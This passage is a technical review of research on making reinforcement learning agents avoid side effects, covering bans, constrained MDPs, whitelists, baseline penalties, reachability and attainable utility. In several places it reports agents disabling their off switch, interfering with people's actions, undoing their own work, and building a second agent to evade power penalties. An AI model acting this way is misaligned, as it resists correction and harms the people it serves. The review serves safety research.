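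The linear program is a more serious bottleneck. It has a variable for every combination of state and action, so each additional yes-or-no feature doubles its size, whether or not the feature is relevant. The researchers acknowledge that the program can be intractable for large problems, and that faster approximate methods may lose the guarantee of safety, optimality or both.

### Choosing one question

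Suppose that the agent already has a safe policy and may interrupt the user once, to ask about k features. It has to choose them before it knows the answers. Let q be the set of features it asks about and c the set the user would actually allow it to change. The value of asking, u(q, c), is the reward of the best policy that changes only features already known to be free and features in both q and c. The maximum regret of q is the most that the agent could lose by asking q instead of some other question q′ of the same size:

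MR(q) = max over q′ and c of [ u(q′, c) − u(q, c) ]

The agent asks the question with the lowest maximum regret, which is called the minimax-regret query. An example adapted from Zhang and colleagues' slides has three carpets and four routes, and the agent can ask about two carpets:

| Carpets the route dirties | Cost of the route |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 |
| 1 only | 1 |
| 3 only | 10 |
| None | 20 |

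A greedy agent asks about carpets 1 and 2, because the route with the lowest penalty needs both. If the user refuses both but would have allowed carpet 3, the agent has to take the route with a penalty of 20, when asking about carpet 3 would have reduced the penalty to 10. Its maximum regret is therefore 10. An agent that asks about carpets 1 and 3 does worst if the user would have allowed 1 and 2. Its penalty is then 1 instead of 0, so its maximum regret is 1. Permission for carpet 1 alone reduces the penalty from 20 to 1, and asking about carpet 3 protects the agent in case the user refuses carpet 1.

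The algorithm finds this question without comparing every possible one. For each candidate question, it uses a hypothetical adversary to find the policy that the agent would most regret being unable to use, then adds the features changed by that policy to the pool of possible questions. When the pool stops growing, it is certain to contain a minimax-regret query. The algorithm also skips any candidate that could not improve on one it has already evaluated.

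Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithm in 1,500 trials on a 6×6 grid with 10 randomly placed carpets. The robot started in the bottom-left corner, could move north, east or northeast, and had to reach a switch in the top-right corner. Entering a carpeted cell carried no penalty, while entering any other cell carried a random penalty between 0 and 1, so the robot generally preferred to walk on carpet. It did not know whether it was allowed to dirty any of the carpets.

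The algorithm matched the regret of an exhaustive search in every case where the researchers ran both, and it was much faster for larger questions. A greedy heuristic took less time and often did as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets. It chose worse questions than the algorithm when the robot could ask about more, and the gap was largest when the robot could ask about four of the ten relevant carpets. When the robot could ask about nearly all the carpets, every method found good questions.

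The left column and top row never had carpets, so the robot always had a safe route. The experiment therefore tested how well the robot chose questions that would improve a safe policy, and included no rooms where the ban made the task impossible.

Minimax regret also doesn't account for how likely the user is to say yes. If the owner almost certainly allows dirt on all three carpets in the table, asking about carpets 1 and 2 has the better expected result. The researchers also gave each carpet a probability of being free and measured expected regret instead. The minimax algorithm still did better than the greedy heuristic, except when the probability was very low and no question helped much, or when it was close to 1 and the greedy heuristic did about as well.

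### Asking until a safe policy exists

If every route to the switch crosses something unknown, the robot has no known safe policy to improve. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, let the robot ask about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. The robot starts with a probability that each unknown feature is free, and tries to ask as few questions as possible on average. A constraint in the linear program requires the robot to reach its goal, because otherwise it could satisfy the ban by standing still.

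In a small example, the robot has two routes to a switch. The upper route changes features 1 and 2, and the lower route changes features 1 and 3. Feature 1 is free with probability 0.5, and each of the others is free with probability 0.6.

The best order starts with feature 1. The user refuses half the time, which blocks both routes, so the robot can stop after one question. Otherwise it asks about feature 2, and about feature 3 only if the user refuses feature 2. The average is 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7 questions.

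Under a simple heuristic, the robot finds the route most likely to be safe and asks about the feature on it that is most likely to be free, so it starts with feature 2. If the user allows the change, the robot must also ask about feature 1. If the user refuses, it asks about feature 3, and then about feature 1 if the lower route is still open. On average, it asks 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2) = 2.24 questions.

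Zhang and colleagues' own heuristic measures how much closer an answer would bring the robot to establishing either that a safe policy exists or that none does. The robot can conclude that none exists once every dominating policy changes at least one feature known to be locked. To establish that one does exist, it uses minimal blocking sets. Locking all the features in such a set would block every route, but freeing any one of them would reopen a route. In the example, these sets are {1} and {2, 3}, and the robot has a safe policy once each set contains a feature known to be free.

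A question's score is the probability of a yes times the share of blocking sets a yes would open, plus the probability of a no times the share of routes a no would rule out. Feature 1 scores 0.5 × ½ + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, while features 2 and 3 each score 0.6 × ½ + 0.4 × ½ = 0.5. So the robot asks about feature 1, which is the best first question.

The score doesn't account for how likely a safe policy is to exist. If feature 1 is free with probability 0.9 and the other two with probability 0.1, the robot still starts with feature 1 and needs 2.71 questions on average. Starting with feature 2 would take only 2.09, because the human is likely to refuse both features 2 and 3, which would show that no safe policy exists. A heuristic that estimates how many questions remain after each answer finds the better order but takes more computation.

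The researchers ran 200 trials per setting on 6×6 grids with random walls and 10 to 14 carpets. Both heuristics needed nearly as few questions as the best possible order, which took about 41 seconds per question to compute with 14 carpets. On 10×10 grids with 40 carpets, the researchers stopped the search for routes and blocking sets after five seconds and let the robot choose from whatever it had found. The heuristic that required more computation still came closest to the smallest possible number of questions. In all these experiments, the researchers assumed that the robot learns nothing about the other carpets from an answer about one. When a real owner allows dirt on one carpet, a robot could probably learn something about the rest and so ask fewer questions.

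If the robot proves that no safe policy exists, it stops and tells the user. Saisubramanian and colleagues object that the approach is therefore unsuitable when the agent should finish its task while causing as little unavoidable harm as possible. If the rug covers the whole floor and the owner has locked it, the robot leaves the box where it is. The ban also doesn't help the robot choose between one dirty push and six, since it forbids both.

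Stopping is excessive if the only harm it avoids is a little dirt, but sensible if every route would destroy something irreplaceable. After hearing that the task is impossible, the user can still change their answer about what is allowed. Stopping must also be safe, as it is for a robot waiting beside a box but not always for a car on a motorway.

### Limits on average harm

Most research on constraints in reinforcement learning limits harm without forbidding it. A constrained MDP adds a cost function to an ordinary MDP, along with a limit d. The agent maximises its reward among policies whose expected total cost, J_C(π), satisfies:

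J_C(π) ≤ d

Achiam and colleagues note that linear programming can solve small problems of this kind when the model is known. The program resembles the one Zhang and colleagues use, except that constraint 2 caps the total cost of visits to harmful states instead of setting those visits to zero.

Suppose the rug's owner sets a limit of 5 units of harm on average. The robot can meet this limit exactly by choosing between the two routes with equal probability. It then averages 7 pushes, but in half of the rooms it does the full 10 units of harm. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains that an agent sometimes has to mix actions at random like this to meet its limits exactly.

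An average can also hide rare disasters. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe an agent that incurs no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its average cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, although each of those 10 episodes exceeds the limit fourfold.

They then tested five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks with a limit of 25. In the worst tenth of episodes, the average cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task also exceeded the limit on average, so those results don't show that averages are misleading. The exception was constrained policy optimisation, the algorithm introduced by Achiam and colleagues, on one task. Its average cost was 19, within the limit, but its average in the worst tenth of episodes was 139. It also earned a reward of only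 2.9, while three of the other algorithms earned about 25.

A ban is the special case in which the cost limit d is zero. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) points out that if costs can't be negative, an expected cost of zero means the agent has no chance of reaching an unsafe state. The paper treats positive limits as appropriate for wear or battery use, but not for collisions with people, where no accident is acceptable.

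A limit of zero is very strict when outcomes are random. If the box has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sliding onto the rug whichever route the robot takes, every route breaks the ban and the robot has to stop. For such cases, Zhang and colleagues (2020) suggest replacing the ban with an upper bound on visits to unsafe states. A small positive bound would let the robot work, but it gives up the absolute guarantee.

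The guarantee also weakens when a problem is too large for linear programming. Constrained policy optimisation trains a neural network in small steps and tries to keep the estimated cost within the limit at each step. Achiam and colleagues prove that, if the agent can carry out the update exactly, the cost after a step satisfies:

J_C ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ limits how far the policy can move in one step, and ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from choosing actions by the new policy instead of the old one. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound allows the cost to exceed its limit by 1,400 times ε, so it can be very loose. In the experiments, the algorithm did much better than the bound guarantees, keeping the cost almost exactly at the limit in the simpler tasks and approximately at it in the others.

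It is harder to train an agent to meet a limit of zero. According to Wagner and colleagues, constrained policy optimisation often produces a policy with low cost but poor reward, because it ignores the task whenever no nearby policy meets the limit. Their method instead requires each update to achieve a fixed fraction of the possible cost reduction, which leaves room for improving the reward. They prove that an idealised version approaches zero cost in any finite MDP where zero cost is possible. The version that trains neural networks only approximates the idealised one, so the trained agent may still cause some harm.

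Tetteh and Fleming tried four stricter kinds of constraint on a navigation task with many hazards. As they tightened each one, the agent's reward fell towards zero while its worst episodes stayed far over the limit. But on simulated running tasks, several methods brought the worst episodes within the limit without losing the reward. They argue that constraints work when an agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding, which was common in the running tasks and rare in the navigation task.

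### Whitelists and changes made by other people

A whitelist also forbids anything that nobody has permitted, but it lists permitted changes instead of permitted features. In *Worrying about the Vase*, TurnTrout proposed an agent that divides what it sees into objects and estimates the probabilities of what each one is. When a vase breaks, the agent's probability for that object shifts from "vase" to "shards". The agent receives a penalty in proportion to the shift, unless the change is on the whitelist. People can build the list by showing the agent examples of acceptable changes. Each permission covers only one direction of change, so a whitelist can allow a dirty rug to become clean without allowing a clean one to become dirty.

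TurnTrout compared this agent with an ordinary reinforcement learning agent in 100 random grid worlds. At reasonable levels of sensor noise, the whitelisting agent completed every level without a side effect, while the ordinary agent broke more than 80 vases. The simulation supplied the object classifications, with some noise, so the test didn't show whether an agent could recognise objects well enough in a real room. The whitelist works through a penalty, which a large enough reward could outweigh.

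The agent receives this penalty no matter who causes the change. If the owner walks across a clean rug in muddy boots, the rug becomes dirty and the robot loses reward, so the robot may earn more by blocking the door. TurnTrout calls such an agent "clingy" and warns that its easiest way to avoid penalties may be to put objects in some kind of protected stasis. In the comments on *Worrying about the Vase*, Abram Demski considered this the most damaging flaw. A safeguard should not make an AI worse if the AI already does what people want, but this penalty would give it a reason to reduce everyone's impact on the world.

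The linear program of Zhang and colleagues avoids this problem only because they assume that features stay the same unless the robot changes them. Without that assumption, the ban would be worse than the whitelist. Constraint 2 excludes every state with a dirty rug, whoever dirtied it, so the robot would have to stop the owner from crossing, however much this interfered with its task. If it could not be certain of stopping the owner, it would conclude that no safe policy exists.

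Another commenter suggested penalising only changes that would not have happened if the agent had done nothing. The agent would then need to predict what the room would be like if it did nothing. TurnTrout replied that this still would not leave people free to respond to the agent. If the owner crosses the rug only because the robot has just delivered the box, the robot is penalised for the muddy footprints.

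## Penalising departures from a baseline

Bans and whitelists both require someone to specify which changes are acceptable. Baseline methods instead penalise change in general, measured as difference from a reference state, or baseline. Anything the agent breaks makes the room differ from the baseline, so the penalty can cover harms the designer never thought of. Krakovna and colleagues accept that a designer can list what to avoid in a narrow set of environments, but doubt that this will scale to more complex and varied ones.

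Not every change is harmful, but researchers give two reasons to treat change as a warning sign. One is that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. The other is that it is hard to specify a reward for everything outside the agent's task. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, divide the ideal reward into a part for the task, which is relatively easy to specify because designers build the agent for that task, and a part for everything else that could happen. A penalty on large changes roughly approximates the second part.

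*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the other reason. Designers can correct a bad reward, but the correction comes too late if the agent has already done something irreversible. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine interferes with every goal that needs the machine's products. The goal the designer should have specified may well be among those goals. An agent that stays able to pursue many different goals will therefore often stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody yet knows what it is.

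Most of these methods give the agent the following reward at each step:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here s′ is the baseline state, d is the deviation measure (the distance between the current state and the baseline), and λ sets how much that distance matters compared with the task. Suppose a dirty rug counts as a deviation of 1 and the penalty applies to the box-pushing robot only once. Route A is then worth −6 − λ and Route B is worth −8, so the robot takes Route B when λ exceeds 2.

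A large enough task reward can still outweigh the penalty, and Krakovna and colleagues rely on this to separate side effects from intended effects. Breaking a vase in its path saves an agent only a few steps, whereas breaking eggs lets it earn the whole reward for making an omelette. A ban on irreversible changes would stop the agent from making the omelette, however large the reward.

### Choosing the baseline

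The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. This works well if only the agent changes the room. If other people change it too, the agent has an incentive to stop them. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. The "clingy" whitelisting agent has the same fault.

In one example gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalised for departures from the starting state may do better by knocking the sushi off before the person can eat it.

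The commenter on *Worrying about the Vase* wanted to penalise only changes that would not have happened anyway. This describes the inaction baseline, which is the state the environment would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person would have eaten the sushi in that case too, so the agent gains nothing by interfering.

However, the inaction baseline can give the agent a reason to undo its own work, a behaviour called offsetting. In a second gridworld, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent can collect the reward and then reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Similarly, a robot that has already earned its reward for delivering a box could reduce its penalty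 by pushing the box back.

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. The baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its latest action. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it off, so the agent has no reason to put it back.

The stepwise baseline also penalises the agent only once for each effect. The other two baselines penalise the box-pushing robot for the dirty rug again after every later push. If the rug lies under the first two of Route A's six pushes, the robot receives six penalties and prefers Route B whenever λ exceeds 1/3. If the rug lies under the last two, the robot receives two penalties and prefers Route B only when λ exceeds 1. With the stepwise baseline, λ has to exceed 2 wherever the rug lies.

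Turner and colleagues point out that each baseline reflects a different assumption about how the environment comes to suit people's goals: that it already does so at the start (starting state), that events will make it do so if the agent does not interfere (inaction), or that people and other processes keep adjusting it in response to the agent (stepwise). The stepwise baseline partly addresses TurnTrout's worry about people's freedom to respond. Once the robot has delivered the box, the delivery is part of the baseline, so the robot is not penalised if the owner then walks across the rug to fetch it.

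But the stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, doing nothing would no longer save it, so the baseline also includes the broken vase. Both research groups therefore use inaction rollouts, which predict what would follow if the agent took its action and then did nothing, and compare this with what would follow if it did nothing at all. Turner and colleagues compare the two predictions at a single later step, while Krakovna and colleagues combine all later steps and give earlier ones more weight.

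Rollouts cause problems too. If the robot's model predicts that the owner will cross the rug to fetch the box, the robot is penalised for the muddy footprints when it makes the final push, so TurnTrout's worry applies again. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps but can't prepare for its landing in the rollout, because the rollout assumes that it does nothing after take-off. They suggest that the rollout should instead assume the agent continues with its current policy.

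### From reachability to attainable utility

One way to measure deviation is by how hard it would be for the agent to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y. The unreachability measure is then

d(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

With γ = 1, this penalises only changes that the agent may be unable to undo. With a smaller γ, it also penalises changes that take time to undo.

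Unreachability doesn't measure the size of an irreversible change. The deviation is 1 after any change the agent can't undo, so the agent gets the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a gridworld where a crate blocks the way to the goal. The shortest path pushes the crate into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer path pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. But pushing the crate back would leave the agent on the other side of it, so the agent can't restore the exact starting state after either path. Both paths get the full penalty, so the agent takes the shorter one.

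Relative reachability instead measures how much harder it has become to reach each state in the environment, and averages the losses:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ over x in S of max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

|S| is the number of states. Pushing the crate into a corner gets a larger penalty than pushing it to the right, because it rules out every state in which the crate is somewhere else.

Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a room with two vases, which has four possible states. With both vases intact, the agent can reach all four. After it breaks one vase, it can reach only two, so the deviation is 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only one, and the deviation is 0.75. Extending the example to more vases gives a deviation of 1 − 2⁻ᵏ for k broken vases. Relative reachability therefore penalises breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one, but less than twice as much. With the stepwise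 baseline, breaking the tenth vase adds less than 0.001.

Like the ban, the measure gives the same weight to every yes-or-no feature that the agent can't restore, because changing any of them halves the number of states it can reach. If the box-pushing robot can't clean the rug, dirtying it has this effect. The deviation is then 0.5 instead of 1, so λ has to exceed 4 before the robot goes round the rug.

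Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner and colleagues, replaces the states in this comparison with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which may have nothing to do with the task. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could earn if it took action a now and then pursued auxiliary reward i as well as it could. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written ∅:

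PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Dividing by the total makes the penalty independent of the scale of the auxiliary rewards, which must be positive for this version. Suppose three auxiliary goals are worth 10, 6 and 4 if the agent does nothing, and 10, 3 and 5 if it pushes a crate. The absolute changes are 0, 3 and 1, so the penalty is 4. Dividing by 20, the total for doing nothing, gives 0.2, so the agent loses 0.2λ for the push.

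AUP generalises relative reachability because reaching a state is one kind of goal. If the designer supplies one auxiliary reward for each state, worth 1 for reaching that state and 0 otherwise, the value for each reward is that state's reachability. This assumes the agent can collect each reward only once per episode. Counting only losses in these values and averaging them then gives relative reachability. Other auxiliary rewards can express more than whether the agent can reach a state.

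AUP penalises gains in the agent's ability to pursue goals, as well as losses. Turner and colleagues include gains to help keep the agent correctable by people. An agent that is about to be switched off has almost no ability to pursue any goal, and it regains that ability by disabling the switch. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also prevent the agent from making desirable changes.

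AUP also takes less computation than relative reachability, which needs a value for every pair of states. The office robot's 400 states form 160,000 pairs, and ten more yes-or-no features would raise that to about 168 billion. AUP needs only one value function for each auxiliary reward, and Turner and colleagues used 30.

### Results in gridworlds

In the 2019 version of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues compared combinations of the three baselines and three deviation measures. They scored each agent from 0 for the undesired behaviour to 1 for the best behaviour, and averaged the scores over 20 runs.

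In the sushi world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 because it usually left the sushi alone. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both led the agent to take the sushi away, for a score of 0. Unreachability didn't lead it to do this, but only because the agent could never return to its starting state and so always received the maximum penalty. With either of the other two baselines, the agent scored nearly as high as possible under every measure.

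In the vase world, the inaction baseline often led the agent to put the vase back on the belt, while the stepwise baseline never did. The inaction baseline also worked with undiscounted relative reachability when the measure counted only losses of reachability. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so the agent incurred no penalty for it and had nothing to offset. In the crate world, unreachability scored 0 with every baseline, while relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1.

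Krakovna and colleagues chose λ separately for each penalty and each world, using a score that took the undesired behaviour into account. A designer who doesn't know the side effect in advance cannot tune λ this way. The agents in the experiments also had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. The experiments therefore show that some combinations can work with a suitable λ, but not that a designer could find that λ.

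Turner and colleagues used a single λ of 0.67 for AUP in five small gridworlds. The agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner in the first, and without bumping into a person in the second. In the third, it had to leave its off switch alone, even though this meant never reaching the goal. In the fourth, it had to rescue a vase from a belt without putting it back, and in the fifth, it had to let a moving pallet reach a person. All the agents except the standard one and the model-free version of AUP planned with a perfect model.

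| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent, no penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
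| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, model-free | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Relative reachability's two failures do not show that it is a worse measure than AUP. Turner and colleagues tested it with the inaction baseline and counted only losses, and versions of AUP with those choices failed the same tests. They expect relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains.

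The model-free agent failed because it compared actions only one step ahead. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent stays on, and γ is 0.996, as in the experiments. Disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore based on a difference of 1, although the difference between staying on and shutting down is about 250.

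Turner and colleagues made each auxiliary reward function by giving every state a random value between 0 and 1. Surprisingly, as few as five of these functions were enough to prevent side effects. This supports their argument that an action that interferes with one goal tends to interfere with many others. But the random rewards could depend on the crate's position only because the states in these small worlds already included it.

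### Tasks the agent may get later

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) derive a penalty from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. An agent that has broken a vase, for example, cannot later put flowers in it.

The method adds a reward for how well the agent could carry out a possible future task:

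r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s), where Vᵢ(s) = E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

Each future task i is to reach a particular state. F(i) is the probability of task i, which the researchers make equal for all states, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps needed to reach that state from s. D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise, as though the task could end at any step. The weight β plays the same role as λ. Complicated future tasks need no separate treatment, because an agent that leaves two vases intact can also do a later task that needs both.

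This version gives the agent a reason to interfere, because a task that involves the sushi is possible only if nobody has eaten it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing, or followed some other default policy, since the start. The real agent gets credit for a future task only when both agents have reached its target:

Vᵢ(s, s′) = E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))]

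Suppose γ is 0.9 and the reference agent needs 5 steps to reach some target. The real agent gets 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 for that task if it needs 5 steps or fewer, but only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 if it needs 10. It loses reward by making tasks harder than they would have been but gains none by making them easier. The reference agent can never reach a state with uneaten sushi, so the real agent gets nothing for saving it.

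Krakovna and colleagues say that an agent with no task has an interference incentive if it would earn more auxiliary reward by departing from the default policy. They prove that their method creates no such incentive when the outcomes of actions are certain. In that case, it gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

The proof does not cover random outcomes. Suppose a person has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase when they walk into the room. The agent should let the person knock it over in that 10% of cases and avoid breaking it in the other 90%, so it needs to know which case it is in. The researchers suggest comparing outcomes under the same random events, but do not know how to do this outside a simulator.

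The method was tested in the sushi and crate worlds, a world with a vase in the agent's path, and two puzzles in which the agent collects coins from behind boxes. A simple reward for being able to return to the starting state prevented side effects only in the vase world. In the coin puzzles, the coins disappear when collected, so the agent loses that reward however it moves the boxes and has no reason to treat them carefully.

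The future-task method with a reference agent avoided both side effects and interference wherever exact calculation was feasible. On the larger coin puzzle, the exact calculation ran out of memory. When a neural network estimated the values instead, the agent caused 1.04 side effects per episode on that puzzle, compared with 3 for an agent with no auxiliary reward. In the sushi world, the agent using estimated values interfered 0.05 times per episode when the method included a reference agent and 0.64 times when it didn't.

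### Offsetting that people want

The future-task method again compares the room with how it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. Krakovna and colleagues chose this baseline because the stepwise baseline removes all offsetting, including some that people want. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase in the house if the agent leaves the door open.

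With the stepwise baseline and a rollout, the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so leaving it open adds no penalty and the agent has no reason to go back and close it. With the original inaction baseline, the vase would still be intact, so the agent reduces its penalty by closing the door.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete, so that it has no reason to undo the task. If the agent earns a reward for as long as the vase is off the belt, it has a reason to keep the vase off. This reward should be manageable to specify, because designers only have to describe what the agent is supposed to do, not everything it should avoid.

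Lindner and colleagues give three objections. A reward large enough to protect the finished task may also make the agent ignore side effects that follow from the task. Some tasks, such as running a factory, have no finished state. An agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing also has a reason to avoid being switched off. They consider offsetting unsolved and suggest using a causal model of the environment. The agent would leave alone anything that results from reaching its goal, but could undo its other effects. In the door example, it would keep the shopping and close the door.

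Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest a compromise based on time. The agent would plan several steps together and compare the result with doing nothing for the same period, so it would not be penalised for closing a door it had just opened. They worry more about an agent reversing changes it made long ago, because people may have made decisions based on those changes. The rule seems reasonable for cases like the door, but someone would have to choose the length of the period, and effects that appear after it ends would not be penalised.

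### When doing nothing is dangerous or unpredictable

Every method that compares acting with inaction needs a sensible definition of doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues noted in their earlier paper that a car on a winding road would crash if it did nothing. Spilling coffee inside the car makes no difference compared with a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for it.

Lindner and colleagues conclude that the baseline should be a safe policy, which an expert might have to design for each application. The future-task paper instead treats the baseline as whatever happens by default, even if that is bad, because the agent does not cause those outcomes. This makes sense for a vase already heading for the end of a conveyor belt, but much less for a moving car whose driver has handed control to the agent. Following the road would be a better baseline, but it is specific to driving, and Krakovna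 and colleagues acknowledge that such a policy is hard to define without reference to the task.

In some environments, even a tiny action eventually changes almost everything. If a robot's movements alter the weather a month later, every movement produces a large deviation from the baseline. A high λ then keeps the robot from doing anything, while a λ low enough to let it act may no longer prevent serious harm. Lindner and colleagues point out that better prediction makes this problem worse, because a more capable agent foresees more of these changes.

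One reply is to describe the world more coarsely, but a coarse description can still include the weather, and a sufficiently advanced agent might change its description to predict better. Lindner and colleagues prefer to compare probabilities. If next month's weather is equally uncertain whether or not the robot moves, the two probability distributions are nearly the same and the deviation is small. In 2021, they knew of no method that did this. Naiff and Goel similarly argue that the agent should consider only effects it can predict.

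Predictable effects can still be unimportant. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will significantly change the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact were measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would count as trivial compared with this change in orbits.

### Harmless and beneficial changes

Lindner and colleagues illustrate this problem with a chemical plant that is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. If one reaction makes 10 kilograms of toxic waste and another makes 30 kilograms of oxygen for the same amount of product, the penalty favours the toxic one. Raising λ doesn't help, because the toxic reaction still scores better than the other until the penalty is so high that the plant shuts down. The same penalty could discourage a plant from removing carbon dioxide from the air,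 even if it could do so at no cost.

The usual reply is to weight some changes more than others. Krakovna and colleagues propose weighting the states in relative reachability and learning the weights from human feedback. Turner and colleagues suggest choosing auxiliary rewards that relate to the agent's work. A factory robot that had already learned to handle vases, clean and make widgets could use those three goals as auxiliary rewards, and would then be penalised for breaking vases, making a mess or damaging the equipment. Both proposals could work, but they give up much of the original advantage. Lindner and colleagues observe that somebody then has to specify what is valuable across the whole environment, which is the kind of reward design these methods were supposed to avoid.

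Some later methods penalise only changes for the worse. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises an action in proportion to the rate at which it causes harm compared with a reference action. A beneficial change then incurs no penalty, provided the agent can tell harm from benefit. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline and averages only the decreases in value. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, an AUP agent that counted only losses disabled its off switch, so such methods may need a separate safeguard against that.

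Reachability and AUP also measure what the agent can do, which may differ from what people can do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this criticism of AUP and the future-task method. If the robot leaves its box at the top of a wheelchair ramp, its own options hardly change because it can easily push the box away again, but somebody in a wheelchair may be unable to get past.

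Penalties on gaining power have a related loophole. Naiff and Goel describe an agent that builds a second agent and lets it act independently. The first agent's own abilities need not increase, however powerful the second becomes. They add that building other agents does not let an agent avoid a penalty on losing abilities.

### Choosing λ

As with the four-legged robot's penalty, λ can be too small to prevent harm or too large for the agent to do its task, and the range between can be narrow. Suppose the box-pushing robot gets a reward of 11 for delivering the box, and at the end loses λ because the box has moved and another λ if the rug is dirty. Route A is worth 5 − 2λ, Route B is worth 3 − λ, and staying put is worth 0, so the robot takes Route B only if λ is between 2 and 3. If the reward for delivery is only 9, the robot doesn't take Route B at any value of λ. It takes Route A when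 λ is below 1.5 and stays put when λ is above that.

Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the designer may miss the useful range. If a delivery is worth 11 and the designer tries λ values of 10, 7, 4 and 1, the robot stays put at the first three and crosses the rug at the last.

AUP's scaling gives the designer some guidance in choosing λ. When the agent ends an episode, it can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal, so the scaled penalty is exactly 1. If finishing the task earns a reward of 1, the agent will not finish it when λ is above 1. For the future-task method, Krakovna and colleagues used the highest weight in a fixed set that still allowed the agent to complete its task. Choosing the weight this way does not require knowing what the side effect is. In the box example, the agent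 takes Route B when the delivery is worth 11, if the designer tries values close enough together. When the delivery is worth 9, it takes Route A, because no weight gives a better result.

A more recent method adjusts λ while the agent is working. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use an AUP-style penalty and raise λ after each bad outcome and lower it gradually after good ones. This keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target. The method requires somebody to recognise a bad outcome when it happens, and λ rises only after some harm has occurred.

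### Later uses of these measures

The central gridworld experiments date from 2018 to 2020. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends AUP to larger environments and also describes the side-effect problem as a game between a person and an AI. The AI has to act before the person reveals the true objective, so its best strategy is to maximise its expected performance over the objectives it considers plausible. This resembles the future-task method, except that the AI can give more weight to objectives that people are likely to have.

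*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a version of AUP that measures changes in what the agent expects, so the agent does not need to know the exact state. This AUP objective is the fourth of five in strict order of priority, and the ordinary task comes last. The two-objective method of Saisubramanian and colleagues instead puts the task first. Researchers also study which actions language-model agents can reverse, and *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites the reachability penalty as earlier work on this question.

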